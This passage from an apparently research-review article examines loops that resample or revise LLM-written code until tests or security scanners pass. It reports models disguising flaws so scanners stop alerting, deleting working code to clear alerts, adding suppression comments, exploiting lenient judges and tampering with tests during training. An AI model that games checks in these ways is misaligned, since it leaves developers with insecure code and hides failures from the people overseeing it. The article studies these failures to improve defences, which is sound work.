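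Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks in the analysis, and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks, more than a tenth of the passing programs were wrong. In one task, the program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. One wrong program converted decimals to whole numbers but passed because the basic tests contained only whole numbers. Other wrong programs passed the basic tests but failed on an empty list or were too slow on large inputs.

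These wrong programs passed the basic tests, but a different scorer could still have distinguished some of them from correct programs. Stroebl and colleagues also asked the models to follow conventions on naming, comments and line length, and the wrong programs that passed the tests broke these conventions more often than correct programs did. A search that selects for clean-looking code would presumably remove this difference, but blind regeneration does not.

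Some of the wrong passes are debatable. The task descriptions often don't say how a program should handle an unusual input, so a reasonable choice can fail the larger suite. One of the 58 studies of faulty checkers reviewed in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) inspected such programs on MBPP and found that only about half were really wrong. The absolute rates on MBPP are therefore probably too high. The comparison between models should be more reliable if unclear tasks affect weak and strong models similarly, which Stroebl and colleagues expected but did not test.

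### Why late passes are worse

Wrong passes also became more common as the number of tries increased, even though each program was an independent draw from the same model. The formula in the first section has no term for the number of tries. It holds for any single task, but not for the combined passes from many tasks of different difficulty.

Most tasks were either easy or hard for a given model. The easy ones passed within a try or two, so those still running after several rejections were mostly hard. A larger share of drafts is wrong on hard tasks.

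Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a simple model, using values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In it, 58% of the tasks are easy and 42% are hard. The language model writes a correct program 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Those values give the following results.

| Try | Hard tasks among those still in the loop | Wrong share of the programs that pass |
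|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 16% |
| 2 | 83% | 42% |
| 3 | 97% | 58% |

The share of passing programs that are wrong stays at 4% for easy tasks and 63% for hard ones, so the overall share rises only because hard tasks account for more of the passes.

Real models varied more than this. The share of wrong programs rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models. The researchers could not explain the difference.

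In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that each rejection lowers the chance that the next attempt will produce a correct answer that the checker accepts. They assume that problems differ in difficulty and that the checker's two error rates are the same for every problem and add up to less than 100%. They conclude that a system with many problems should try each one once before retrying the failures.

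That order saves a lot of effort but doesn't increase the share of problems eventually solved. In one simulation, the checker passed 25% of wrong answers and rejected 5% of right ones. Llama 3.1 8B eventually solved 90.3% of school mathematics problems whether it stayed with each problem or moved on, compared with 99.0% under a perfect checker. The missing problems had left the loop because the checker passed a wrong answer.

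Real checkers' error rates vary by problem. Iyengar found that a language model judging software patches was more lenient on easy issues than on hard ones. This should somewhat reduce the effect of difficulty, because each wrong draft on a hard issue is less likely to pass. It may not cancel the effect, because hard issues also lead to many more wrong drafts.

### What one more try is worth

If wrong programs that pass their tests cause harm, another try can lower the expected score even when computing is free. To test this, Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program that passed a score of 1, a wrong program that passed a negative score, and an unanswered task a score of 0. They then replayed each model's 200 samples per task in 1,000 random orders and recorded the average score for every possible limit on tries.

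With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in that comparison. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero tries, so it was better not to use the model at all.

If w is the share of wrong programs among those that pass on a given try, a pass on that try is worth (1 − w) − 4w on average. The limits are so low because this value is positive only when w is below 20%. In the table above, the first try meets that condition, with w at 16%, but the second doesn't.

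The penalty of 4 is an assumption, and Stroebl and colleagues don't claim to know the right figure for any real project. It may be well below 1 for a script that someone will run once and check by eye, and far above 4 for code that handles passwords. At lower penalties, some models did best with many more tries, particularly those whose share of wrong programs rose slowly.

The models tested are also old. The strongest, GPT-4o, gained almost nothing from resampling on HumanEval because it solved most tasks on the first try. Newer models presumably gain even less on tasks this simple. The argument applies to tasks that current models still find hard, which are also the tasks on which people would most want to let them keep trying.

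### Rejections as evidence

The same reasoning applies to the first section's two invented generators. The scorer passes 78.7% of drafts from the ordinary one and 13.5% from the one that writes only unsafe code. Suppose that 1% of requests reach the unsafe generator, and that nobody knows in advance which ones.

Out of 10,000 requests, 9,900 go to the ordinary generator and 100 to the unsafe one. The numbers still without a pass after three draws are:

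- Ordinary: 9,900 × 0.213³ = 95.7
- Unsafe: 100 × 0.865³ = 64.7

The unsafe generator's share of the remaining requests is 64.7 / (95.7 + 64.7), or 40%, up from 1% at the start.

On the fourth draw, 78.7% of the 95.7 ordinary requests pass, which is 75.3. Of these, 2.6 are unsafe, because 2.7% of the ordinary generator's drafts are both unsafe and accepted. Another 8.7 passes come from the unsafe generator (13.5% of 64.7), and all of those are unsafe. The unsafe share of passes on the fourth draw is therefore

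(2.6 + 8.7) / (75.3 + 8.7) = 13.5%

The same calculation for the first draw gives 280.8 unsafe passes out of 7,804.8, or 3.6%.

| Draw | Unsafe generator's share of requests still in the loop | Unsafe share of passes on this draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 4% | 4.1% |
| 3 | 14% | 6.1% |
| 4 | 40% | 13.5% |
| 5 | 73% | 34% |
| 6 | 92% | 67% |

The scorer is equally accurate in every row, and only the history of the request differs. A loop has that history on record but loses it if it reports only the final pass.

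The overall average barely shows this, because only 160 of the 10,000 requests reach a fourth draw. With unlimited tries, the unsafe share of all accepted code is 4.4%, not much above the 3.6% for first draws. Yet those 160 requests produce 68 of the 440 unsafe programs that the loop accepts, which is one reason to limit retries.

A run of rejections can also mean that the scorer is wrong. Brown and colleagues checked 122 problems from CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming tasks, and found 35 whose tests rejected at least some solutions known to be correct. Some of those tests accepted only one output where several were correct. A correct program then passes only if it happens to produce that output, and the loop keeps resampling until one does. The invented example assumes instead that false alarms fall on safe drafts at random. If they cluster on certain requests, some requests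 with many rejections will be harmless ones whose safe drafts the scorer often rejects, and the shares in the table will be too high.

### Stronger models and the same tests

Iyengar reanalysed the programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released and measured the share of wrong programs that passed, rather than the share of passing programs that were wrong. That share rose with the model's ability across 17 models on HumanEval, from 1.5% for Vicuna 7B to 31% for GPT-4o. It also rose with ability on MBPP and CodeContests.

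This is compatible with the 2024 result that a larger share of weaker models' passes are wrong. As a made-up example, suppose Vicuna is right 10% of the time, GPT-4o is right 85% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program. Of 100 Vicuna drafts, 10 correct ones and 1.4 wrong ones would pass, so 12% of its passes would be wrong. Of 100 GPT-4o drafts, 85 correct ones and about 4.7 wrong ones would pass, so 5% of its passes would be wrong.

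The stronger model's accepted code is more reliable because the model makes fewer mistakes, even though the tests catch a smaller share of them. In the terms used for risk scorers, a better generator has a lower u (less of its code is bad) and a higher m (a larger share of its bad code is disguised). Crude errors tend to fail any test, and a capable model presumably avoids most of them.

A team that measured its scorer on an old model's output would therefore overestimate how many of a new model's mistakes the scorer catches. Iyengar recommends remeasuring a checker whenever the generator changes.

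Adjusting the threshold may help when the score is numeric, but a pass-or-fail test suite has no threshold to adjust. Iyengar compared two Llama models using 19 reward models, which are language models trained to score answers. At a fixed threshold, the stronger Llama's wrong answers passed more often than the weaker one's under 16 of the 19. After he adjusted the threshold so that each Llama's correct answers passed at the same rate, the stronger Llama's wrong answers passed more often under only 9, about what chance would produce.

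Asking a language-model judge several times and taking the majority verdict helped on some tasks and not on others. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judge accepted wrong answers a quarter less often with nine calls than with one. On a set of mathematics problems, the acceptance rate for wrong answers rose slightly, from 50.7% to 53.4%, because the judge already accepted many of them on most calls.

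A short trial can also make a checker look better than it is. Iyengar proves that with N tries, wrong passes lower the success rate by at most N times the average chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer. If that chance is 1%, three tries lose at most three percentage points, and the checker seems nearly perfect. *ROC-N-Reroll* (Dorner and colleagues, 2026) shows that performance with many tries generally can't be predicted from performance with few. Both results are about correct answers, but a team that tests a security loop with two or three retries and then deploys it with fifty could have the same problem.

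### When accepted programs become training data

Developers also use this loop to make training data for models, by sampling many solutions and keeping those that pass a checker. Rao and colleagues call large sampling budgets a "probability amplifier" for hard problems. Solutions that would rarely pass in a few tries end up in the training data, and more of them are wrong when the problem is hard.

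All the calculations above assume that the generator stays the same, but training changes it. A model trained on code that passed becomes more likely to write similar code. If some of that code passed by mistake, the model can learn to write more like it, and blind regeneration gradually becomes a search guided by the scorer.

Most of the studies that Gupta and Joshi review use reinforcement learning, with the checker's verdict directly as the reward. Checkers differ considerably in their figures, even on mathematics, where answers are relatively easy to check.

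| Checker | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language-model judge, on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, on artificially corrupted answers | 2.0% | 39.2% |

If errors are random, a model should in theory learn at a speed proportional to J, which is 1 minus the two error rates. J is 0.50 for the judge and 0.59 for AceMath, so by this measure they are about equally useful for training. They differ much more as filters for code or answers. By the odds rule in the first section, a pass from the judge multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by 0.40, while a pass from AceMath multiplies them by 0.03. This comparison is rough because the two were tested on different material. Even in training, one study found that accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting right ones when J was the same.

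Random errors in training rewards do surprisingly little damage to some models. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the model still reached 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% when trained with correct rewards. A different model collapsed when they reversed 30%.

Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much worse. As judges, Llama-3-70B wrongly passed responses with no real content, such as a stock opening phrase, 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o did so 14.6% of the time. When researchers trained a model against a judge with this weakness, 94% of the model's outputs turned into one such phrase. In another experiment, they trained a model against a checker deliberately built to reward a particular keyword, and its accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. The model did not learn to exploit a similar flaw that worked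 only half the time.

The study closest to Stroebl and colleagues' setting had a milder result. It trained a model with the basic MBPP tests, which miss some errors. These gaps inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on held-out problems changed by only 0.2 points, and incorrect programs that passed the tests did not become more common over 800 training steps. One likely reason is that each task's tests have different gaps, so the model had no single trick to learn. A security scanner applies the same rules to every program, so its gaps may be easier to learn.

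Even a small share of cheating examples in the training data can lead a model to cheat. Before reinforcement learning, one team trained six models on worked solutions, 1.2% of which cheated by tampering with the tests. Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed, while the others cheated little or not at all. Filtering the examples by whether they solved the task, rather than whether they passed the tests, removed the problem.

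Some of the apparent conflicts in this literature arise because researchers studied different types of error. One group studied random errors and concluded that an imperfect checker is good enough. Another studied wrong reference answers that matched the model's own mistakes and concluded that noisy data is destructive. Other disagreements are unresolved. Some researchers advise developers to prefer a checker that rarely accepts wrong answers, while others advise them to maximise J, which can favour a different checker. Researchers also disagree about why one model improved by 21 points on MATH-500 when trained with completely random rewards. It may have seen the test problems before, in which case its other results on that test are doubtful too. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

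Nearly all the error rates come from fixed collections of answers, although a model's answers change as it trains. In one study outside training, a checker without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak generator's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong one's. Iyengar's result for unit tests was in the same direction. If this also happens during training, a checker would catch a smaller share of a model's mistakes as the model improved, but Gupta and Joshi found no study that had measured this directly.

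## Generated code revised until a security scanner reports nothing

Most of the coding products in the first section use a static analyser to score risk, so the closest evidence on them comes from studies in which a model revises its code until an analyser reports nothing. In these studies, models make some real repairs, and stronger models make most of them. Other flaws remain without triggering an alert, and many programs raise no alerts but no longer work.

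### What an analyser can match

A static analyser compares source code with a set of rules. Bandit, a free analyser for Python, parses the code into a tree and looks for patterns such as a call to a risky function. Semgrep's rules are written much like the code they match. CodeQL also traces data through the program, from places where untrusted input arrives to operations where it could do damage.

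Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, point out that a rule flags any code that matches its pattern, even code the task requires, which causes false alarms. Pattern rules also can't detect a missing permission check or a mistake in the program's logic.

Missing checks are a particular problem for generated code. *SPLASH* (Rahman, Akil and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that hashes a password without a salt, the random value that makes identical passwords produce different hashes. The program runs, returns the expected result and passes its unit test. A rule can easily ban a dangerous function by name, but the flaw here is a missing step. A rule can sometimes require one step to accompany another, though this is much harder for something like a permission check, because the code alone doesn't show who should have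 access.

Scanners that trace data through a program can also miss flaws. *Position* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that unpacked an untrusted login token with a function that can execute code hidden in the data. CodeQL failed to trace the token inside an error-handling block and reported nothing, though Bandit flagged the program.

### How much a pass from an analyser is worth

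*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared static analysers with human reviewers on 1,080 programs that GPT-4o had written and then revised after criticising its own work. Each task was designed to provoke one type of flaw, and the reviewers checked only for that type. They found it in 39% of the programs and judged the other 61% secure. Semgrep passed a similar share, 60%, but these were often different programs. It flagged only 54% of the programs that the reviewers found flawed, and CodeQL flagged 34%.

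Lunghi and colleagues compared alerts from Semgrep and Bandit with independent security checks on three sets of Python tasks. They chose RiskyPy because its tasks usually trigger alerts, SecEvalPlus because its tasks rarely do, and BaxBench because its most common alert conflicts with the task's requirements. The table shows their results for working programs written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of their three models. These rows are below the results for the human-reviewed programs. The last two columns are calculated from the precision and recall reported in the two papers.

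| Programs | Analyser | Unsafe before scanning | Unsafe programs flagged | Safe programs flagged | Unsafe among passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-reviewed | CodeQL | 39% | 34% | 11% | 32% |
| Human-reviewed | Semgrep | 39% | 54% | 32% | 30% |
| Human-reviewed | Both must pass | 39% | 58% | 36% | 30% |
| RiskyPy | Both must pass | 46% | 94% | 86% | 27% |
| BaxBench | Both must pass | 41% | 32% | 36% | 42% |
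| SecEvalPlus | Both must pass | 62% | 4% | 2% | 61% |

("Both" means CodeQL and Semgrep for the human-reviewed programs, and Semgrep and Bandit for the others.)

Adding CodeQL to Semgrep barely helped, because CodeQL mostly caught the same flaws. On BaxBench, code that passed was slightly more likely to be unsafe than unscanned code. The analysers did best on RiskyPy, the most favourable setting by design, but they also flagged most of the safe programs there, so a loop would spend much of its time revising safe code.

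*A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) reports that CodeQL can miss more than 20% of the vulnerabilities in generated code. The paper's manual check suggests that this is an understatement. Of 21 programs with a confirmed flaw, CodeQL caught 2, Bandit caught 3, and a third analyser, Bearer, caught 9. The sample is small and comes from one model, but the result is consistent with the other studies, which also found that analysers miss many vulnerabilities.

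SPLASH covers far more programs, 63,684 of them, which 12 models wrote for 899 tasks. Each task had separate tests for whether the program worked and whether it was secure. Rahman and colleagues ran Bandit, Semgrep and two analysers for C and C++, and counted only findings that matched the type of flaw the task was about. The four tools produced a matching finding for 15% of the working programs that failed a security test, and for 12% of those that passed.

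These two rates are so close that passing the scan is almost no evidence that code is secure. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 working drafts are insecure. The scanner flags 15% of those and passes 255. It flags 12% of the 700 secure drafts and passes 616. The insecure share of accepted code is then 255 / 871, or 29.3%, compared with 30% of all drafts. In the first section's terms, roughly 85% of the insecure code was already disguised before any loop began.

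A real scanner would also report other types of findings, so it would reject more drafts than this. Some of those extra rejections would presumably be insecure code and others false alarms, but the SPLASH figures don't show the proportion of each.

### Drafts that repeat the same mistake

When one draft is insecure, the next is often insecure too, so a blind loop may not reach secure code. In SPLASH, 86% of the insecure working programs had no secure siblings among the other programs that the same model wrote for the same task at the same randomness setting. Each program had at most two siblings, so this doesn't prove that a secure version would never appear. But 86% is far above chance. About 37% of the working programs were insecure overall, so if insecurity didn't depend on the task, two siblings would both be insecure only about 14% of the time.

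Most of the repetition comes from the task. The task explained 57% of the variation in whether a working program was insecure, while the choice among the 12 models explained 6%. Nearly every draft is secure for some tasks and flawed for others. The tasks with mostly flawed drafts are a milder form of the first section's second generator, whose passing outputs were all unsafe.

The prompts may be partly at fault, because some of the security tests check a requirement that the task description never mentions. For one type of flaw, missing limits on the resources a program can use, this was true of 98% of tasks. A model that omits the same unstated limit every time is consistent, but it is debatable whether it has made a mistake.

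Better models reduce the share of insecure programs much more than the analysers do. Among working programs, the insecure share was 24% to 60% for the 11 open models and 21% for GPT-4.1-mini. It was 6% for Claude Opus 5 and 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Rahman and colleagues tested these two on only 80 tasks. If the analysers performed equally well on Opus 5's code, which the study doesn't report, the insecure share would be 5.8% among programs that passed, down from 6%. When either of these two models wrote an insecure program, its other programs for the same task tended to be insecure too.

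When two small Qwen models ran as agents that could use tools for up to ten steps, 31% and 34% of their working programs were still insecure.

### Code that passes because it no longer does its job

A draft can pass because it is safe or disguised, but also because it no longer does what the user asked for. An empty function, for example, has no vulnerabilities. This is also a wrong pass under the definition in the first section, because the code is incorrect, but the danger is different.

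Dai and colleagues found a great deal of this when they tested four techniques for making generated code more secure. SVEN and SafeCoder rely on extra training, and CodeGuard+ steers the model's choices as it writes. The fourth, PromSec, regenerates code until the scanner Bandit finds nothing. After each scan that finds flaws, a separate neural network alters the code to remove them, and the language model turns the result into a new prompt from which it writes the next version.

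Earlier evaluations had mostly tested whether code was secure and whether it worked on separate sets of tasks. Dai and colleagues tested both on the same programs. One program that CodeGuard+ had "secured" contained only import statements and the first line of a function, with no body.

With GPT-3.5 on a set of 1,140 Python tasks, PromSec raised the share of programs that passed Bandit from 75% to 85%, but the share that passed all of their unit tests fell from 51% to 32%. The share that both worked and passed all three of the study's analysers fell from 32% to 24%.

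The researchers also inspected broken programs written by DeepSeek-Coder, an open model, by hand. Before PromSec, 146 of the model's programs worked but had at least one alert. After PromSec, 63 of these had no alerts but failed their tests. In 58 of the 63, PromSec had removed the code that contained the flaw, and the other five did something unrelated to the task.

Much of the damage probably comes from clumsy methods and fairly weak models rather than from the pressure to clear Bandit's alerts. PromSec also broke 70% of the working programs that had no alerts. Removed code was the most common problem with the other three techniques too, and none of them repeats until a scanner reports nothing. PromSec's loop then accepts the damaged code because Bandit reports no problems in it.

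*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test of PromSec in which CodeQL rated 98.5% of the output secure, but 60% of the output didn't work and only 13.3% passed tests for both function and security.

A capable model can break a program by following a security alert that conflicts with the task. BaxBench tasks require web applications that accept connections from outside their own container, but Semgrep has a rule against the setting that allows this. Lunghi and colleagues told the models to put the task first if it conflicted with an alert, but the models still removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases.

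When DeepSeek-V4.1-flash revised its code in response to Semgrep's alerts, the share of applications with an alert fell from 34% to 4%. The share that could be successfully attacked fell from 32% to 22%, but the share that worked also fell, from 66% to 48%. Because an attacker can't exploit a server that can't be reached, the drop in successful attacks doesn't by itself show that the code became safer.

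This resembles the unguided PDF search, where random changes usually broke the malware before the classifier accepted it. Broken code is generally less dangerous than disguised code, because somebody is likely to notice that a feature has stopped working. Unit tests catch much of the broken code, within the limits described in the previous section. In research, however, broken code can make a loop look far more successful than it is.

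### Good results, and the scanner that measured them

Some studies of scanner feedback report large improvements. In Feedback-Driven Security Patching (FDSP), the model uses Bandit's report on the code to propose several repairs, then rewrites the code with each one. Alrashedy, Aljasser and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Static Analysis for Feedback-Driven Security Patching in LLM-Generated Code*, found that this reduced vulnerabilities by up to 33% when measured with Bandit and 12% when measured with CodeQL.

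An earlier version of the work, *Can LLMs Patch Security Issues?* (2023), shows that Bandit supplied the feedback. CodeQL was therefore the held-out scorer, and it measured an improvement about a third as large as Bandit's. Some of the gap may exist because CodeQL reports fewer problems to begin with, which leaves less room for a reduction. CodeQL's 12% improvement is the better guide to real security, but neither analyser checks whether the repaired program works.

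In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o up to ten rounds to fix problems that the security scanner Bandit and a code-quality checker had found in its answers to 470 programming tasks. The share of programs in which Bandit found security issues fell from over 40% to about 13%. Bandit also supplied the security feedback during the revisions, so a program whose only security flaws were ones it couldn't detect would have counted as secure.

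This loop did include unit tests, and the share of programs that passed them rose by about ten percentage points, which is a clear advantage over PromSec. However, the tests protected only programs that already worked. If the old and new versions both failed, the loop kept the one with the lower total for reported issues. More than 60% of the programs failed their tests at the start, and for those the loop chose between versions using only the analysers' results until one passed.

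In the paper's example of a successful fix, the original program inserted a table name directly into a database query, which Bandit flagged as a possible way for an attacker to inject commands. GPT-4o replaced the name with a placeholder that the database fills in later. This is the standard repair for ordinary values, but SQLite, the database in the example, doesn't allow a placeholder for a table name, so the new query would fail every time. Blyth and colleagues count the alert as resolved, which is correct because Bandit no longer flags the code.

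They also found that 5% of the rounds added new security issues. This figure includes only issues Bandit can detect, so the true rate may be higher.

### What the flagged programs turned into

Lunghi and colleagues tested FDSP with security checks that didn't depend on the analyser in the loop. They also ran FDSP with Semgrep instead of Bandit, and added a control in which the model reviewed its own code without a scanner. Another method, which they call Steering, runs Semgrep after each new line. If Semgrep raises an alert, Steering deletes the code from that line onward, adds the alert to the prompt and lets the model continue.

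The table shows how DeepSeek-V4.1-flash did on RiskyPy, as a share of all tasks.

| Method | Works and safe | Works but unsafe | Doesn't work | Works with no alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 52.5% | 43.8% | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Self-review without a scanner | 63.5% | 26.0% | 10.5% | 26.5% |
| FDSP with Bandit | 66.2% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 53.9% |
| FDSP with Semgrep | 61.6% | 10.1% | 28.3% | 58.4% |
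| Steering | 64.4% | 17.8% | 17.8% | 57.1% |

FDSP with Bandit raised the share of working, safe programs by about 14 percentage points. The share of working but unsafe programs fell by about 32 points, and the remaining 19 points or so went to programs that no longer worked. Self-review without a scanner achieved most of the same gain in safe code, so much of the benefit may come from having the model look at its code again.

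The last column rose much more than the first. Across three models, FDSP (with either analyser), Steering and a related method significantly increased the share of working programs without alerts in all 12 comparisons. They significantly increased the share of working, safe programs in only two comparisons, both with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash.

That contrast doesn't mean the other ten loops mostly hid flaws, because between 39% and 52% of the working RiskyPy programs with alerts were safe to begin with. Removing a false alarm from a safe program makes it look better without changing its security.

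For Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a much smaller model, the paper's percentages are enough to reconstruct a full count of what happened to its 73 programs under FDSP with Semgrep.

| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Works, safe, no alerts | 7 | 20 |
| Works, safe, has alerts | 16 | 0 |
| Works, unsafe, has alerts | 24 | 0 |
| Works, unsafe, no alerts | 6 | 14 |
| Doesn't work | 20 | 39 |

The loop did very well by the analysers' measure, raising the number of working programs without alerts from 13 to 34, but the total number of working, safe programs fell from 23 to 20. Disguised code, meaning unsafe programs without alerts, rose from 6 of the 30 working, unsafe programs to all 14 of them. This is much like the shift in the first section's invented example.

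The loop revises programs in response to alerts, so the original six disguised programs, which had none, are probably still among the 14. If so, of the 54 programs that started with an alert, 13 ended up safe and working, 8 ended up unsafe and working, and 33 didn't work. Unsafe programs would then be 8 of the 21 initially flagged programs that ended up working and without alerts.

Those eight could be flaws that the model rewrote into a form Semgrep couldn't match, but there are other explanations. A program can have two flaws, only one of which triggers an alert, and fixing that one leaves the other in place. A repair can also introduce a new flaw. Lunghi and colleagues label a case "silenced" when Steering removed the alert but the program still worked and was still insecure, and they warn that the label doesn't necessarily mean the vulnerability was hidden. In each case, a developer who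 relies on the scan is left with insecure code and no alert.

The security verdicts are also uncertain, because they came from a language model. It agreed with each of two human experts on 72% to 74% of a sample of 50 programs, while the experts agreed with each other on 66%. The counts are as small as 8 and 14, so a few different verdicts would change the result noticeably.

### When an alert leads to a real repair

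The type of alert seems to matter a lot. Lunghi and colleagues found that feedback worked best for rules with a local fix, such as switching to a safer library for reading XML files. Both Qwen models often broke the program when a repair required restructuring it. When an alert is specific and the fix is simple, repairing the code is about as easy as disguising the flaw.

GPT-4o's criticism of its own code in Firouzi and Ghafari's programs provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. When its comments named particular functions or lines, 64% of the results were secure, compared with 56% when it gave only general advice, such as to validate inputs. GPT-4o may have commented more specifically on the easier programs, so the comments didn't necessarily cause the difference.

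Some repairs fix the obvious problem but leave a subtler one. One of these programs was supposed to redirect visitors only to approved pages, and GPT-4o had added a check on the text of the address. The check didn't examine the site name, so a carefully constructed address could still send the visitor elsewhere. GPT-4o repeatedly presented this version as secure, and neither analyser flagged it. The model fixed the problem once the researchers mentioned this kind of trick.

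A cruder way to silence an alert is to add a suppression comment. Bandit and Semgrep let programmers use these comments to make the analyser skip a line, usually because its alert is a false alarm. If a model adds one to a flawed line, the next scan will miss the flaw unless the loop runs the analyser with suppression turned off.

Repeated revision can also make code worse when no scanner is involved. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten secure programs in C and Java and had GPT-4o "improve" each one ten times in a row, under four kinds of instruction. They report a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds. The baseline for this increase is unclear, since the starting programs had no known flaws.

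The experiment behind this figure was narrower than a test of feedback loops in general, though people sometimes cite it as evidence against them. The model received no scanner findings between rounds, and only one of the four kinds of instruction asked for better security. Those security requests led to 38 vulnerabilities over the whole experiment, compared with 158 for requests to add features. Even so, only 27% of the security-focused rounds made the code more secure on balance, mostly in the first three rounds. A scanner loop that keeps revising after the real problem is fixed, perhaps because of a false alarm, could do similar damage.

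### Choosing between finished drafts

Rahman and colleagues propose a different use for extra drafts. Their system, also called SPLASH, compares several finished programs for the same task and picks the one that looks most secure. It relies on a second language model, the auditor, which doesn't need to be told in advance what kind of flaw to look for.

The auditor receives a program with its comments removed, so that a reassuring comment can't influence it. It gets two instructions in turn. One asks it to review the code for security and the other for readability and style, and both tell it to reproduce the code unchanged if nothing needs fixing. The auditor doesn't actually write anything. SPLASH only measures how likely it would be to reproduce each token, or small piece of text, under each instruction. The difference is the token's audit pressure:

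d = log p(token | style review) − log p(token | security review)

The pressure is high where a security reviewer would change something that a style reviewer would leave alone. In one example, a program passes a user's formula to a function that executes any code it receives. The auditor gave the program's next token a probability of 51% under the style instruction but less than 1% under the security instruction, where it assigned more probability to a safer way of reading the formula. The pressure is therefore at least log(0.51 / 0.01), or about 3.9.

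This can also reveal a missing check, which is hard for analysers to detect. If the security reviewer would have inserted a check at some point, the existing line that follows that point becomes less likely.

SPLASH adds up the positive pressures within each statement, takes the highest statement total as the program's score, and picks the program with the lowest score. Adding up the whole program would penalise long programs, because small random differences accumulate, and secure programs are often longer because they contain more checks.

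The main test used groups of up to six working drafts that included at least one secure and one insecure program.

| Way of choosing | Secure program picked |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.0% |
| Fewest matching analyser findings | 55.7% |
| The draft its own model was most confident about | 64.7% |
| Asking the auditor whether the code is vulnerable, yes or no | 74.2% |
| Audit pressure | 74.3% |

Choosing by analyser findings was hardly better than choosing at random. Choosing by audit pressure was much better, but so was asking the same auditor a yes-or-no question, so the more elaborate calculation is unnecessary if the only goal is to choose a program. In a smaller comparison, choosing by audit pressure yielded a secure program 77% of the time, and using GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge did so 68% of the time, though the margins of error overlap.

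Audit pressure can also flag individual programs. On that smaller sample, with false alarms held at 12%, it caught 32% of the insecure working programs, the analysers caught 18%, and the two together caught 37%. If 30% of drafts were insecure, accepting only those that passed both checks would lower the insecure share to about 23%, a worthwhile improvement on 29.3%, but most of the insecure code would still pass.

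The larger limitation is that choosing among drafts helps only when some working drafts are secure and others are not. Just 1,305 of nearly 9,900 combinations of task and open model met that condition. In some of the others no draft worked, and in many the working drafts were all secure or all insecure.

For those insecure groups, the more useful output may be the location of the flaw, which the yes-or-no question doesn't give. Audit pressure ranked the vulnerable statement first in 58% of insecure programs, compared with 9% for a random order. The labels came from analyser findings, so the test left out most missing checks. A second test avoided this by using 808 pairs of insecure and corrected programs. In 77% of the pairs, the line with the highest audit pressure was one that the correction had changed. Rahman and colleagues suggest automated repair as the next step, with the model revising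 the line that the auditor flags.

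## Hardened classifiers and safer loops

Defenders can make the classifier harder to fool, or they can change what the loop does with its verdicts. Most research has gone into the classifier, and several methods work well against the kinds of code changes their designers anticipated. Changes to the loop are simpler but have been tested much less, although simple arithmetic is enough to assess some of them.

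### Scores that additions cannot lower

Attackers often get malware past a classifier by adding harmless-looking content. A monotone classifier prevents this because adding a feature can never lower its score. Formally, a classifier f is monotone if f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever every feature is at least as large in x′ as in x.

Suppose a classifier scores programs on three yes-or-no features. It adds 3 points if a program reads saved passwords and 2 if it sends data to a server. It subtracts 3 if the program has help pages, because most legitimate programs have them and most malware doesn't. It rejects any program that scores above 3. A monotone version can't subtract points, so it ignores the help pages.

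| Program | Reads passwords | Sends data | Help pages | Ordinary score | Monotone score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password thief | Yes | Yes | No | 5, rejected | 5, rejected |
| The same thief with help pages | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2, accepted | 5, rejected |
| Honest password manager | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2, accepted | 5, rejected |
| Thief whose password reading goes unrecognised | No | Yes | No | 2, accepted | 2, accepted |

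Padding fails against the monotone classifier because adding help pages no longer lowers the score. But the padded thief and the honest password manager have the same values for all three features, so no classifier that uses only those features can distinguish them. The ordinary classifier accepts both, and the monotone one rejects both.

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, measured this loss in detection on over a million programs. They dropped any feature that an attacker could easily change in both directions. They kept features such as imported functions, because adding an unused one is easy but removing one that the malware needs is not. Their classifier caught 62% of malware with false alarms on 1% of harmless programs. Its detection rate was about 13% lower than that of an ordinary classifier with unrestricted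 features.

An attacker can still evade a monotone classifier by removing malicious features, as Microsoft explains and the last row of the table shows. Removing them is hard for a tool that patches finished files, but a language model can often write the same behaviour in a form the classifier doesn't recognise.

Monotone scoring is also a poor fit for vulnerable code. Programmers often repair a flaw by adding something, such as a permission check or a salt. If additions can't lower the score, the repaired program scores at least as high as the flawed one, and the loop keeps rejecting it.

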